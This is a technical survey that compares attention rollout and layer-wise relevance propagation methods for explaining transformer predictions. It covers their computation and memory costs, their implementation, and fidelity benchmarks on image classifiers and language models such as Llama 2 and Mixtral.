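You et al. showed, by regrouping a product, that the results of rules for single operations also depend on how a programmer writes the model. AttnLRP gives a gate half of the relevance but holds a normalisation scale constant, and a rule based on a single multiplication can't distinguish the two.

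Lee and Millan Arias tested fidelity on only four of the models, two image classifiers and two question-answering language models, and did not test it on Whisper or Mamba. On the base-size ViT, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between the deletion curves. For that test, they tuned γ and sent relevance only through the value path, skipping the softmax. The result shows that DynamicLRP can match specialised software when someone chooses suitable rules for the architecture.

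## Computation, memory and running time

Every method starts with the forward pass that produces the prediction. Plain rollout needs nothing more from the model. Gradient and relevance methods add a backward pass, and perturbation methods repeat the forward pass with parts of the input removed or suppressed.

| Method | Passes for one heatmap | Stored during the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | One forward | One layer's attention maps and the running product |
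| Gradient-weighted rollout | One forward, one backward | All attention maps, unless recomputed |
| Transformer Attribution | One forward, one backward for gradients and one for relevance | All intermediate values |
| CP-LRP and AttnLRP | One forward, one modified backward | All intermediate values, unless recomputed |
| Removing one token at a time | One forward per token | Nothing from earlier layers |

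The backward pass for a heatmap takes less computation than the one used in training. A linear layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and another to pass gradients back to its input. Training needs a third for the gradients of the weights. A heatmap doesn't use those gradients, so LXT's *Quickstart*, the tutorial for the library that implements AttnLRP, switches them off. The backward pass then takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and a model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each needs 14 GB less memory.

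For a text of 4,096 tokens, removing each token once takes 4,096 forward passes, while LRP needs the equivalent of about two. Methods that test combinations of tokens can require even more computation. Achtibat and colleagues ran KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from many partly masked inputs, only on vision transformers because it was too computationally demanding for larger language models. A perturbation method has to repeat its runs at each layer to score hidden neurons too, while LRP covers all layers in a single backward pass.

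Removing patches can take fewer passes than LRP when a user wants heatmaps for many outputs. Each logit needs its own backward pass, but one forward pass with a patch removed shows that patch's effect on every logit. For all 1,000 ImageNet classes, LRP needs 1,000 backward passes per image, while removing each of a ViT's 196 patches takes 196 forward passes. Rollout needs one pass because it gives the same map for every class.

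### Memory for the attention maps

An attention map has one entry for each pair of tokens, so eight times as many tokens need 64 times as much memory. These are the sizes for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, such as Llama 2-7b, at 2 bytes per entry:

| Stored maps | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.5 MB | 34 MB |
| One layer | 17 MB | 1.1 GB |
| All 32 layers | 0.54 GB | 34 GB |

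Rollout doesn't need all of these maps in memory at once. It multiplies the layers in the order the forward pass computes them, so a program can average a layer's heads, update the running product R and discard the maps. R is only as large as one head's map. At 4,096 tokens, the 32 matrix products take about 4.4 trillion arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of the forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model. Alternatively, the program can keep the 32 averaged maps, which take 1.1 GB, and compute only the row of interest, starting from the top layer. Each step then multiplies a single row by a matrix, which takes far fewer operations.

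Gradient-weighted rollout must multiply each head's map by its gradient before averaging the heads. The gradients become available only after the forward pass, starting with the top layer, so the lowest layer's maps must be stored the longest. A program that saves every map and gradient before combining them needs 69 GB at 4,096 tokens. Following only the [CLS] row from the top layer down reduces this to the 34 GB taken by the maps, because each gradient can be discarded after use.

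LRP has the same problem when the model uses standard attention, because the backward pass needs the attention weights to send relevance to the values.

### Recomputing instead of storing

Checkpointing saves memory by repeating part of the forward pass. The program stores the token vectors at selected layers and discards the other intermediate values. When the backward pass reaches a group of layers, the program recomputes that group's discarded values from the nearest stored vectors.

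If each stored point and each layer's intermediate values take one unit of memory, a program with 36 layers in six groups needs six units for the stored points and six for the group it is recomputing, or 12 instead of 36. With 144 layers in 12 groups, it needs 24. Quadrupling the number of layers doubles the memory, so memory grows with the square root of depth. Achtibat and colleagues give this growth rate for LRP in a table, although they call it logarithmic in the text.

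In the 32-layer example, if each token vector has 4,096 entries, the vectors for 4,096 tokens take 34 MB per layer, while a layer's attention maps take 1.1 GB. It is therefore better to store the vectors at every layer, for a total of 1.1 GB, and recompute the maps one layer at a time. The stored vectors and one layer's maps together take about 2.1 GB, compared with 34 GB for all the maps.

Checkpointing requires two forward passes and one backward pass, about 50% more arithmetic than LRP without checkpointing. Achtibat and colleagues describe the computation as constant relative to a forward pass. The number of passes does not grow with the length of the text, but each pass takes longer on a longer text.

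### Attention kernels that never store the map

Many models now run attention with a fused kernel such as FlashAttention, which computes the attention map in small blocks and recomputes them during the backward pass. This avoids the largest use of memory, storing the whole map, but rollout needs that map.

A rollout program can switch back to standard attention or recompute the maps one layer at a time from the queries and keys. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which traces the reasoning of image-and-text models as they generate text, uses standard attention where text attends to the image and FlashAttention where text attends only to text. It also prioritizes storing layers 11 to 20 and combines the rows of each completed reasoning step. If 2,000 tokens form 40 steps, combining the rows reduces storage by a factor of 50.

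Gradient-weighted rollout usually reads the attention maps and their gradients through hooks, so it also needs standard attention. In principle, a program could avoid this by rebuilding both the maps and the gradients block by block from the queries, keys, values and output gradients, because the gradient for an attention weight is the dot product of the gradient at the head's output and a value vector.

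LRP needs only the gradients at the queries, keys and values, which a fused kernel already provides. CP-LRP only requires treating the queries and keys as constants before they enter the kernel. For AttnLRP, LXT applies the halving at the kernel's inputs and outputs. The values then receive half as much relevance as under plain Gradient×Input, and the queries and keys receive a quarter as much. In the earlier worked row, the relevance of the values falls from 3 to 1.5, and that of the query and keys falls from 0.49 each to 0.12 each.

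### Implementing the rules with constants

PyTorch's `detach()` returns the same number but blocks the gradient. The pseudocode below calls this operation `constant`. CP-LRP needs it in two places, and a third line adds the identity rule for activations:

```
# attention
A = softmax(Q @ transpose(K) / sqrt(d))
O = constant(A) @ V

# LayerNorm, before its learned weights
y = (x - mean(x)) / constant(sqrt(var(x) + eps))

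# activation function f
y = z * constant(f(z) / z)
```

The prediction does not change, because each line returns the same value as before. Arras and colleagues handle the case z = 0 by setting the activation's output to a constant zero. The neuron then passes back no relevance, and the program never divides by zero.

AttnLRP keeps the normalisation and activation lines but replaces the attention lines. Half of each product stays in the gradient calculation and the other half becomes a constant:

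```
half(p) = 0.5 * p + constant(0.5 * p)

S = half(Q @ transpose(K) / sqrt(d))
A = softmax(S)
O = half(A @ V)
```

`half` leaves the product's value unchanged but halves the gradient for each factor, and therefore each factor's relevance. In a gated MLP, the product of the gate and the signal also goes through `half`. The softmax stays unmodified because AttnLRP's softmax rule is already the same as Gradient×Input.

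Both methods finish with ordinary Gradient×Input:

```
logit = model(embeddings)[target]
G = gradient(logit, embeddings)
heatmap = sum(embeddings * G, over each token's vector)
```

The γ-rule for images requires more computation because it treats positive and negative contributions differently. Arras and colleagues show how to implement its extreme form, the z⁺-rule, by summing the positive contributions to get z⁺ and replacing the layer's output z with z⁺ × constant(z/z⁺). For contributions of 2 and −0.5, this gives 2 × constant(0.75), which still equals 1.5, but the gradient reaches only the first input. The extra sum adds arithmetic to every linear layer that uses the rule.

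Programs that calculate relevance explicitly are slower. At each layer, LXT's original version divides the relevance by the output, passes the result back through the layer and multiplies it by the input. That input is the output of the layer below, which then divides by it, so the two steps cancel. The Gradient×Input version omits these steps and multiplies only once, at the layer where the user wants the scores. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) adopts this version for that reason in a forecasting model, and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many predictions.

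### Measured running times

Ali and colleagues timed several methods on the SST-2 film reviews. Rollout took much less time than a prediction, so their figures must leave out the forward pass. The last column adds it back.

| Method | Time for the explanation, seconds | Including the prediction, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| CP-LRP, both rules | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| CP-LRP, attention rule only | 0.014 | 0.038 |
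| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.017 | 0.041 |

CP-LRP takes about 1.5 times as long as a prediction, and gradient-weighted rollout about 1.7 times. CP-LRP is faster than Gradient×Input because treating some terms as constants removes parts of the backward calculation. The gradient methods differ by only a few milliseconds, and the relative running times could change for longer texts.

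Achtibat and colleagues tested longer inputs, from 32 to 4,096 tokens, on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Using four A100 GPUs with 40 GB each, they compared AttnLRP with perturbation methods that need one forward pass per token. They left gradient-weighted rollout out of the plots because it performed similarly to AttnLRP. The perturbation methods could handle the 70-billion-parameter model at 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP ran out of memory at a shorter length, even with checkpointing.

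At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of that model take 140 GB of the available 160 GB. One layer has 64 heads, so its attention maps take another 2.1 GB at 4,096 tokens, and the backward pass needs several arrays of that size at once. Achtibat and colleagues did not use FlashAttention because they thought they needed access to the attention weights. LXT's current method for fused kernels does not need that access, so their memory results probably overstate what AttnLRP needs today.

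The benchmark also estimates energy cost, assuming 130 watts per GPU and a price of $0.16 per kilowatt-hour, or about 8 cents per hour with four GPUs running. Because these estimates are calculated from the running times, they are not an independent check on them. They also leave out the price of the hardware.

Arras and colleagues measured the speed-up from replacing explicit rules with Gradient×Input by comparing their small toolbox, LRPx, with the original version of LXT on the first 1,000 sentences of their subject-verb test. For AttnLRP, the median speed-up was 1.83 to 1.98 times on BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama 3.2-1B, depending on the GPU. The median sentence length was 28 tokens for BERT and nine for Llama. On inputs this short, the fixed overhead of starting each operation can take up much of the running time, so the speed-up may differ for long documents.

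### The current software

LXT has since adopted the faster approach. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, which describes LXT version 2.1, now recommends the Gradient×Input version. The explicit version remains available for studying the rules and debugging. The speed-up measured for LRPx is therefore no longer a reason to choose it over LXT.

The recommended version replaces selected functions in an existing model class, and the user then runs a normal forward and backward pass. It supports Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Support for Qwen 3 is experimental because its heatmaps give too much relevance to the first token. The replacements rely on the internal code of other libraries, and version 2.1 lists one tested release of each. The developers state that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

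LXT also works with quantised models, which store weights in fewer bits, as long as it accumulates relevance at 16-bit precision. Mixtral 8x7b with 4-bit weights needs about 30 GB of GPU memory in the explicit version, according to LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version*.

Vision transformers need extra computation because the user has to choose γ. LXT takes its γ-rule from Zennit, an older LRP library. The tutorial tries every combination of three values for the convolution and five for the linear layers, which takes 15 forward and backward passes for one image. The user then picks the best heatmap by eye. The user can reuse the chosen values for other images, so the search matters less for a large collection.

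DynamicLRP, which works on single tensor operations, avoids model-specific code but has to search for values that PyTorch did not store. Lee and Millan Arias prove that its running time stays within a constant factor of a forward and backward pass. The extra memory grows with the number of operations that need such a search, and the base-size ViT has 224 of them among 779. They measured these speeds on that model:

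| Method | Iterations per second | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |

DynamicLRP was 1.6 times as fast as AttnLRP but used more memory. The DynamicLRP paper attributes the memory difference to AttnLRP's software, which does not need to keep the full computation graph. On VGG16, a convolutional network, DynamicLRP was slower than Zennit, running 21.79 iterations per second to Zennit's 29.41, and again used more memory.

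The tenfold gap in running time between AttnLRP and Gradient×Input seems to contradict the claim that they need about the same amount of computation. The γ-rule probably explains much of the gap, since it adds matrix products to the linear layers, and the explicit rules add further work. Language models can use the ε-rule throughout, so AttnLRP should run at much closer to the speed of Gradient×Input on them. The memory figures are also hard to compare, because Gradient×Input used more than twice as much memory as AttnLRP even though it does not inherently need more, possibly because the program also calculated gradients for the weights.

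## Fidelity on image classifiers

Class-dependent heatmaps usually outperform plain rollout on image classifiers, but the margin varies with the images and with what the test removes. Most direct comparisons between rollout and relevance propagation date from 2020 to 2024 and use the original ViT. Studies from 2026 also cover photographs with several objects and newer model designs.

### Rollout against Transformer Attribution

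In their 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues masked pixels in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the accuracy of a base-size ViT. They also compared the heatmaps with hand-drawn object masks. These are their results for the predicted class:

| Method | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Area between the curves | Overlap with object masks (mIoU) |
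|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 | 37.13 | 61.95 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 33.05 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 19.64 | 30.85 | 57.94 |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 | 21.56 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 | 7.46 | 40.82 |
| LRP down to the pixels | 43.49 | 41.94 | 1.55 | 32.89 |

Rollout came second by the area between the curves. It was about one point behind Transformer Attribution when the least relevant pixels were removed first, so it was nearly as good at finding pixels the model didn't need. It was three points behind at finding the pixels that mattered most. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a map that is the same for every class can still cover that object.

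Transformer Attribution's lead over rollout in segmentation depends on the metric. The lead is 6.5 points in mIoU, which requires a threshold to turn each heatmap into a mask. In mean average precision, which needs no threshold, it is 1.27 points (86.03 versus 84.76).

### Noise control and softmax relevance

The 2024 comparison by Achtibat and colleagues covers three ViT models and 3,200 ImageNet images. They set single pixels to zero and recorded the logit instead of the accuracy. The scores are areas between the two deletion curves, so higher is better. Image patches are 16 pixels wide in ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-16, and 32 in ViT-L-32.

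| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

Gradient weighting doubles rollout's score on the two models with 16-pixel patches. The γ-rule, which dampens noise in the linear layers, makes a larger difference, raising CP-LRP's score by 3.53 on ViT-B-16 and by about 2 on each of the larger models.

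Passing relevance through the softmax adds only 0.13, 0.20 and 0.07. The last gain is hardly larger than the standard errors of the two scores, 0.04 each. So for standard ViTs, the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP matters far less than the choice of rule for the linear layers.

Achtibat and colleagues used the deletion test both to choose the γ settings for the best methods and to rank the methods. They also tuned the two rollout methods, but searched only for a threshold above which to discard extreme attention weights. The wider search for LRP rules may have given LRP an advantage, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 2.60 and 6.06.

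### Pixel maps and patch maps

A test that deletes single pixels may favour methods that score single pixels. Rollout gives one score to each of the 196 patches, while a pixel map can rank all 50,176 pixels separately. Deleting the top 10% of pixels in rollout's order removes an area equal to about 20 patches, whereas deleting the top 10% in a pixel map's order can remove about 26 of the 256 pixels in every patch.

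The separate deletion curves for ViT-B-16 suggest that scattered damage hurts the model more. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, the area under the logit curve was 4.01 for gradient-weighted rollout, 3.63 for SmoothGrad and 1.48 for AttnLRP. The logit therefore fell more slowly with gradient-weighted rollout's ranking than with SmoothGrad's, even though SmoothGrad, a pixel method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored no better than random overall.

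When the least relevant pixels were removed first, gradient-weighted rollout scored 6.22 and SmoothGrad scored 3.58. Removing compact regions seems to keep the logit high whether the most or least relevant pixels are removed first. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels a shift that affects both equally, but a pixel map can still produce scattered deletions in one order and compact deletions in the other, which a patch map cannot.

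Resolution can't be the whole explanation, though. KernelSHAP assigned scores to only about 100 regions per image and still reached 4.71 on ViT-B-16, although it has the advantage of fitting those scores to the model's output on 2,000 partly masked images, which resemble the test images. CP-LRP with the ε-rule scores every pixel but did no better than gradient-weighted rollout on this model. Larger patches did not widen the gap either, since gradient-weighted rollout scored 40% as much as AttnLRP on ViT-L-16 and 44% on ViT-L-32.

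Another study from 2024 found a very different order. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, removed the most relevant features first from 1,000 ImageNet images and measured the accuracy of a base-size ViT. They scored the results so that higher is better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 26.5 |
| CP-LRP | 33.3 |
| Rollout | 35.4 |
| AttnLRP | 38.5 |
| Raw attention | 44.6 |
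| Gradient-weighted rollout | 58.2 |

Gradient-weighted rollout is almost 20 points ahead of AttnLRP here, although AttnLRP scored more than twice as high in the other test. Either deleting units larger than pixels or running LRP without a tuned γ-rule could cause such a reversal.

LibraGrad holds much the same factors constant in the backward pass as CP-LRP with the identity rule. With these changes, Gradient×Input at the pixels scored 38.6, almost the same as AttnLRP. FullGrad+, which sums Gradient×Input over all layers and includes the biases, scored 63.1 with the changes and 44.2 without them. Holding these factors constant clearly helps, but a heatmap that uses only the pixels misses much of the benefit. Summing over the layers may average out noise that the γ-rule otherwise has to suppress.

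The evidence therefore supports LRP with a tuned γ-rule for ranking single pixels, but it does not show that LRP is better at ranking patches. This could be tested directly by summing each pixel map within patches and deleting whole patches for every method, with LRP's γ-rule switched on.

### Photographs with more than one object

A class-specific map is more useful when the image contains several classes. Su and Luo tested this in 2026 on a base-size ViT by setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time. They used ImageNet and photographs from Pascal VOC and COCO that each contain two classes. The table gives the area between the deletion curves, averaged over five random seeds.

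| Images | Rollout | Transformer Attribution | Attention Guided CAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

The paper labels the Transformer Attribution column "LRP" but cites Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method for it, so the column provides no evidence about CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

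On ImageNet, rollout's score is 70% of BiCAM's. On the two-class images, that share falls to 32% for VOC and 41% for COCO. The separate curves help to explain the drop. On VOC, about three-quarters of rollout's deficit arises when the patches ranked most important are deleted first, compared with about a third on ImageNet. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat and the heatmap is meant to explain the "dog" prediction, rollout may rank the cat first, and deleting the cat leaves the evidence for "dog" in place.

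Rollout's maps also overlapped poorly with the queried objects. Their intersection over union was 7% on VOC and 13% on COCO, compared with 37% and 30% for BiCAM.

Su and Luo chose BiCAM's layers and softmax temperature using VOC, which could inflate its score there. But none of the settings they tried lowered its score close to rollout's. With only the last layer, BiCAM scored 0.350, more than twice rollout's 0.148. Transformer Attribution and Attention Guided CAM, which also use gradients of the queried class, beat rollout by a wide margin on these images too, so the result does not depend on BiCAM's formula.

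### Newer architectures and other kinds of image

Plain rollout needs a full attention map and a [CLS] token, so it has no standard form for many recent models. Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with 14 other methods on two convolutional networks and eight transformers. They used the Pointing Game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the annotated object. LIME, one of the 14, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for partly masked images.

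| Model | Rollout | Grad-CAM | LIME | AttnLRP | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DeiT-B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Swin | – | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT | – | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| MobileViT-v2 | – | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | – | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | – | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
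| MaxViT-S | – | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

HiLRP has the highest average score over the eight transformers, 0.91, followed by AttnLRP with 0.88. Each score comes from 100 images, so a difference of 0.04 amounts to four images. In the paper's own table, LIME's scores vary less between architectures (0.80 to 0.90) than HiLRP's (0.70 to 0.98), although the paper says HiLRP has the smallest spread.

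In a second test, Nishankar and colleagues measured how well the scores agree with Shapley values, which they estimated by masking segments of 50 images in many different orders. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-T, it was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM. These results support using HiLRP on EfficientViT-B2, which has linear attention and on which Grad-CAM also fails to find the object, but they don't show that HiLRP is better than Grad-CAM in general.

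The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 methods on eight of the same ten models. In its Pointing Game, any point inside the object's bounding box counted as a hit. The average box covers 59% of the image, so a random point scores about 0.61. Rollout scored 0.64 on ViT-B, barely better than chance, while AttnLRP scored 0.83.

The benchmark and the HiLRP comparison are best treated as a single experiment rather than as independent replications. For 11 of the 13 methods, the two papers report identical Pointing Game scores on every model they share. The sample size is uncertain, because one paper gives it as 100 images and the other as 1,000.

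For the gradient and Grad-CAM methods, the benchmark also uses a stricter measure, which is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. A map that spread its score evenly would get 0.18. Grad-CAM's score on Swin fell from 1.00 to 0.51, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any model. Under the Pointing Game, the rankings of methods on different models had an average correlation of only 0.35, so a method that works well on one architecture may not work well on another.

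Rollout did best in the part of the benchmark that measures how much a map changes when the image is changed slightly. Its map changed by 0.09 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.93 for AttnLRP and 1.94 for Grad-CAM. But rollout's maps were also nearly flat, and a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. In an example from Wróbel and colleagues, the regions highlighted by AttnLRP and LeGrad moved to different features after a rotation of 5 degrees and a shift of 20 by 8 pixels. Such a shift also changes how the patches divide the object, so some of the change in the maps may come from the model itself.

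The benchmark takes the absolute value of every score before evaluating it, so a patch that strongly opposes the class looks like one that strongly supports it. This doesn't affect rollout, whose scores are never negative, but it can give AttnLRP's highest score to a patch that opposes the class.

Results on specialised images are also mixed. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, the area under the deletion curve for a small ViT (lower is better) was 0.221 with rollout, 0.492 with Grad-CAM and 0.480 with a random order. Grad-CAM's poor score may reflect the choice of layer, because this version used the last encoder layer, where the gradient can vanish at the patches. On 200 images of defective products from another dataset, MVTec, rollout did worse than RISE, a method that averages the model's responses to random masks.

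*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that Grad-CAM beat a gradient-weighted form of rollout on blood-cell images and breast ultrasound, for all four transformers tested and whether pixels were deleted or restored. Achtibat and colleagues found the reverse on ViT-B-16, where Grad-CAM scored 0.27 and gradient-weighted rollout 2.60. The kind of image may explain the difference, but the studies may also have calculated Grad-CAM differently, since the name covers many calculations.

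### Limits of the tests

The filler can make images look unnatural and affect how much evidence a deletion removes. Painting a black cat's pixels black changes almost nothing, even if the model relies on them. Setting pixels to zero makes them black if it happens before the program normalises the colours. After normalisation, zero usually stands for the average colour of the training images. Filler also affects methods that use masks to build their heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues gave KernelSHAP a filler value of 0.5 because zero lowered its score. Differences in filler and in the size of the deleted regions may explain why AttnLRP scored 6.19 on a base-size ViT in the 2024 comparison but only 1.46 in the DynamicLRP paper.

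Segmentation tests avoid masked images, but they measure whether a heatmap looks plausible rather than whether it is faithful, because an object mask shows where a person sees the object. If a classifier recognises boats partly by the water around them, a faithful heatmap should highlight the water, which would lower its segmentation score. An unfaithful heatmap can also score well. Nishankar and colleagues tried a control that placed the same blurred spot at the centre of every image, without using the image or the model. It had the highest average precision and intersection over union of anything they tested, because the objects in their dataset are mostly large and central.

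The threshold also changes the intersection over union for the same heatmap. Suppose an object covers the first three of five patches, and the heatmap scores are 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. A threshold at the mean, 0.36, selects two patches and gives an intersection over union of 2/3. A threshold at 0.5 selects one patch and gives 1/3.

This may explain why two of the studies disagree. Chefer and colleagues used the mean as the threshold and found that Transformer Attribution overlapped with objects better than rollout did. Su and Luo used half of the maximum after rescaling, and on ImageNet they found an overlap of 20% for Transformer Attribution and 36% for rollout. Of the area that Transformer Attribution selected, 91% lay on the object, but it covered only 22% of the object. Its map was in the right place but too sharply peaked for that threshold. The two studies also used different object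 annotations.

Faithfulness Correlation, another common measure, did not separate the methods. It masks random sets of pixels and checks whether sets with a higher total score cause a larger drop in the output. Across 118 combinations of model and method, Nishankar and colleagues found average correlations between −0.07 and 0.09, while results for single images typically varied by 0.23. They conclude that modern transformers are too robust to masking for the measure to work.

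The settings may explain these results as much as the models do. The August benchmark, which reports the same range, masked 224 pixels at a time, or 0.4% of the image, and repeated this 20 times per image. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers also vary by about 0.23, so the results look like chance. *Does Explainability Transfer?* leaves larger masks and more repetitions to future work. The finding does not apply to the deletion test, which removes pixels until little or nothing is left and produces large differences between methods.

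## Fidelity on language models

In the text tests, every method gives one score per token, so none can gain an advantage by ranking smaller units than the others, as can happen in the image tests. The results still vary with the model and the task. Plain rollout does slightly better than a random order on small classifiers but worse than random on a large language model, and the relative ranking of gradient-weighted rollout and CP-LRP reverses between the two main comparisons.

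### Small text classifiers

Ali and colleagues compared the methods on seven text datasets. Their classifiers took the tokeniser and word embeddings from a pretrained BERT and reached an accuracy of 81.3% on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB film reviews. These are the results for the activation task, which starts with "unknown" markers and restores the highest-ranked words first:

| Area under the activation curve (higher is better) | SST-2 | IMDB | Mean of seven text datasets |
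|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.553 |
| Attention of the last layer | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.582 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.588 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.689 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.709 |
| CP-LRP | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.770 |

On SST-2, rollout scores a fifth of the way from a random order to CP-LRP, and gradient-weighted rollout scores almost two-thirds of the way. Tracing attention through all the layers is hardly better than using only the last layer's attention. Gradient×Input beats gradient-weighted rollout on five of the seven datasets, even though its scores don't add up to the output.

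The order of the methods is less clear on the pruning task, which removes the words with the smallest absolute scores first. CP-LRP is again the best method on all seven datasets, but rollout beats gradient-weighted rollout on three of them, including IMDB, with an error of 1.04 against 1.63. Clipping may explain this, because it makes gradient-weighted rollout give a score of zero to a word that strongly supports the opposite verdict. The test then removes that word along with the filler words, which changes the logits. Rollout can rank the same word high because it scores attention regardless of which verdict the word supports.

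Ali and colleagues also tested graph transformers on molecules and on handwritten digits divided into regions. On molecules, the activation scores ranged only from 0.620 for last-layer attention to 0.707 for CP-LRP. On digits, last-layer attention scored 0.862 but rollout only 0.358, barely above the random order's 0.324. The digit model has two layers, so rollout adds just one more attention map, yet this lost most of the signal. Gradient weighting raised the score only to 0.426.

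### Llama 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5

Achtibat and colleagues ran the deletion test on Llama 2-7b with 4,000 texts per dataset. They deleted a token by setting its embedding to zero. For film reviews, they froze the model and trained one linear layer on its output, which classified 93% of the validation reviews correctly. For Wikipedia, they gave the model the first 512 tokens of an article and explained its prediction of the next token.

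They also used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, with Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL. The main score on SQuAD v2 is the proportion of questions for which the highest-ranked token belongs to the correct answer. The number in brackets is the intersection over union between the answer and all tokens with positive scores. AtMan, one of the baselines, suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output.

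| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
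| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

The Llama scores are areas between the two deletion curves, measured in logits. AttnLRP leads in both Llama tests and on Mixtral, and ties with gradient-weighted rollout on Flan-T5.

The question-answering scores call for more caution. They cover only questions that the model answered correctly, and they rest on the assumption that it needed only the answer tokens. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't quite true. When they asked Mixtral which country Normandy is in, AttnLRP ranked "France" highest and CP-LRP ranked "Normandy" highest. The test counts the CP-LRP map as a failure, although the model has to find "Normandy" in the passage to answer.

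Gradient-weighted rollout usually ranks the right token first, but its overlap with the answer is poor. Its scores are never negative, so every faint positive score in the background enlarges the selected area. AtMan has the best overlap on Mixtral, where the task is to find a phrase that the model copies, but does worse than random on film reviews, where the task is to rank the many words that contribute to a verdict.

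### Why rollout does worse than random

Achtibat and colleagues attribute rollout's weakness to noise and to its lack of dependence on the output, but neither fully explains a score of −3.49. Noise alone would bring the score close to zero. A clearly negative score means that the tokens rollout ranks lowest tend to matter more than those it ranks highest.

A likely cause is the causal mask, which stops tokens in a decoder such as Llama 2 from attending to later ones and makes rollout's weights pile up at the start of the text. Suppose a text has three tokens and each one spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see. The attention rows are then (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). Averaging with the identity and multiplying across layers gives these scores for the last position:

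| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| 32 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

Attention is uniform in this example, but the scores still drift to the start because weight can never move to a later position. After 32 layers, as in Llama 2-7b, rollout ranks the tokens in the order they appear in the text, with the most recent one last. The most recent words are often the most useful for predicting the next one, so a deletion test that removes the "least relevant" tokens first would quickly destroy the prediction. In practice, language models often attend heavily to the first token, which strengthens the drift.

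Gradient-weighted rollout scores 9.79 under the same mask. Its matrices Ā are usually small compared with the identity, so the product contains mostly one-link routes and little drift builds up. Multiplying each uniform attention matrix in the example by 0.01 before adding the identity gives scores of 0.14, 0.12 and 1.11 after 32 layers, with the identity contributing 1 of the 1.11. The gradient also reduces the score of a first token whose value vector is tiny.

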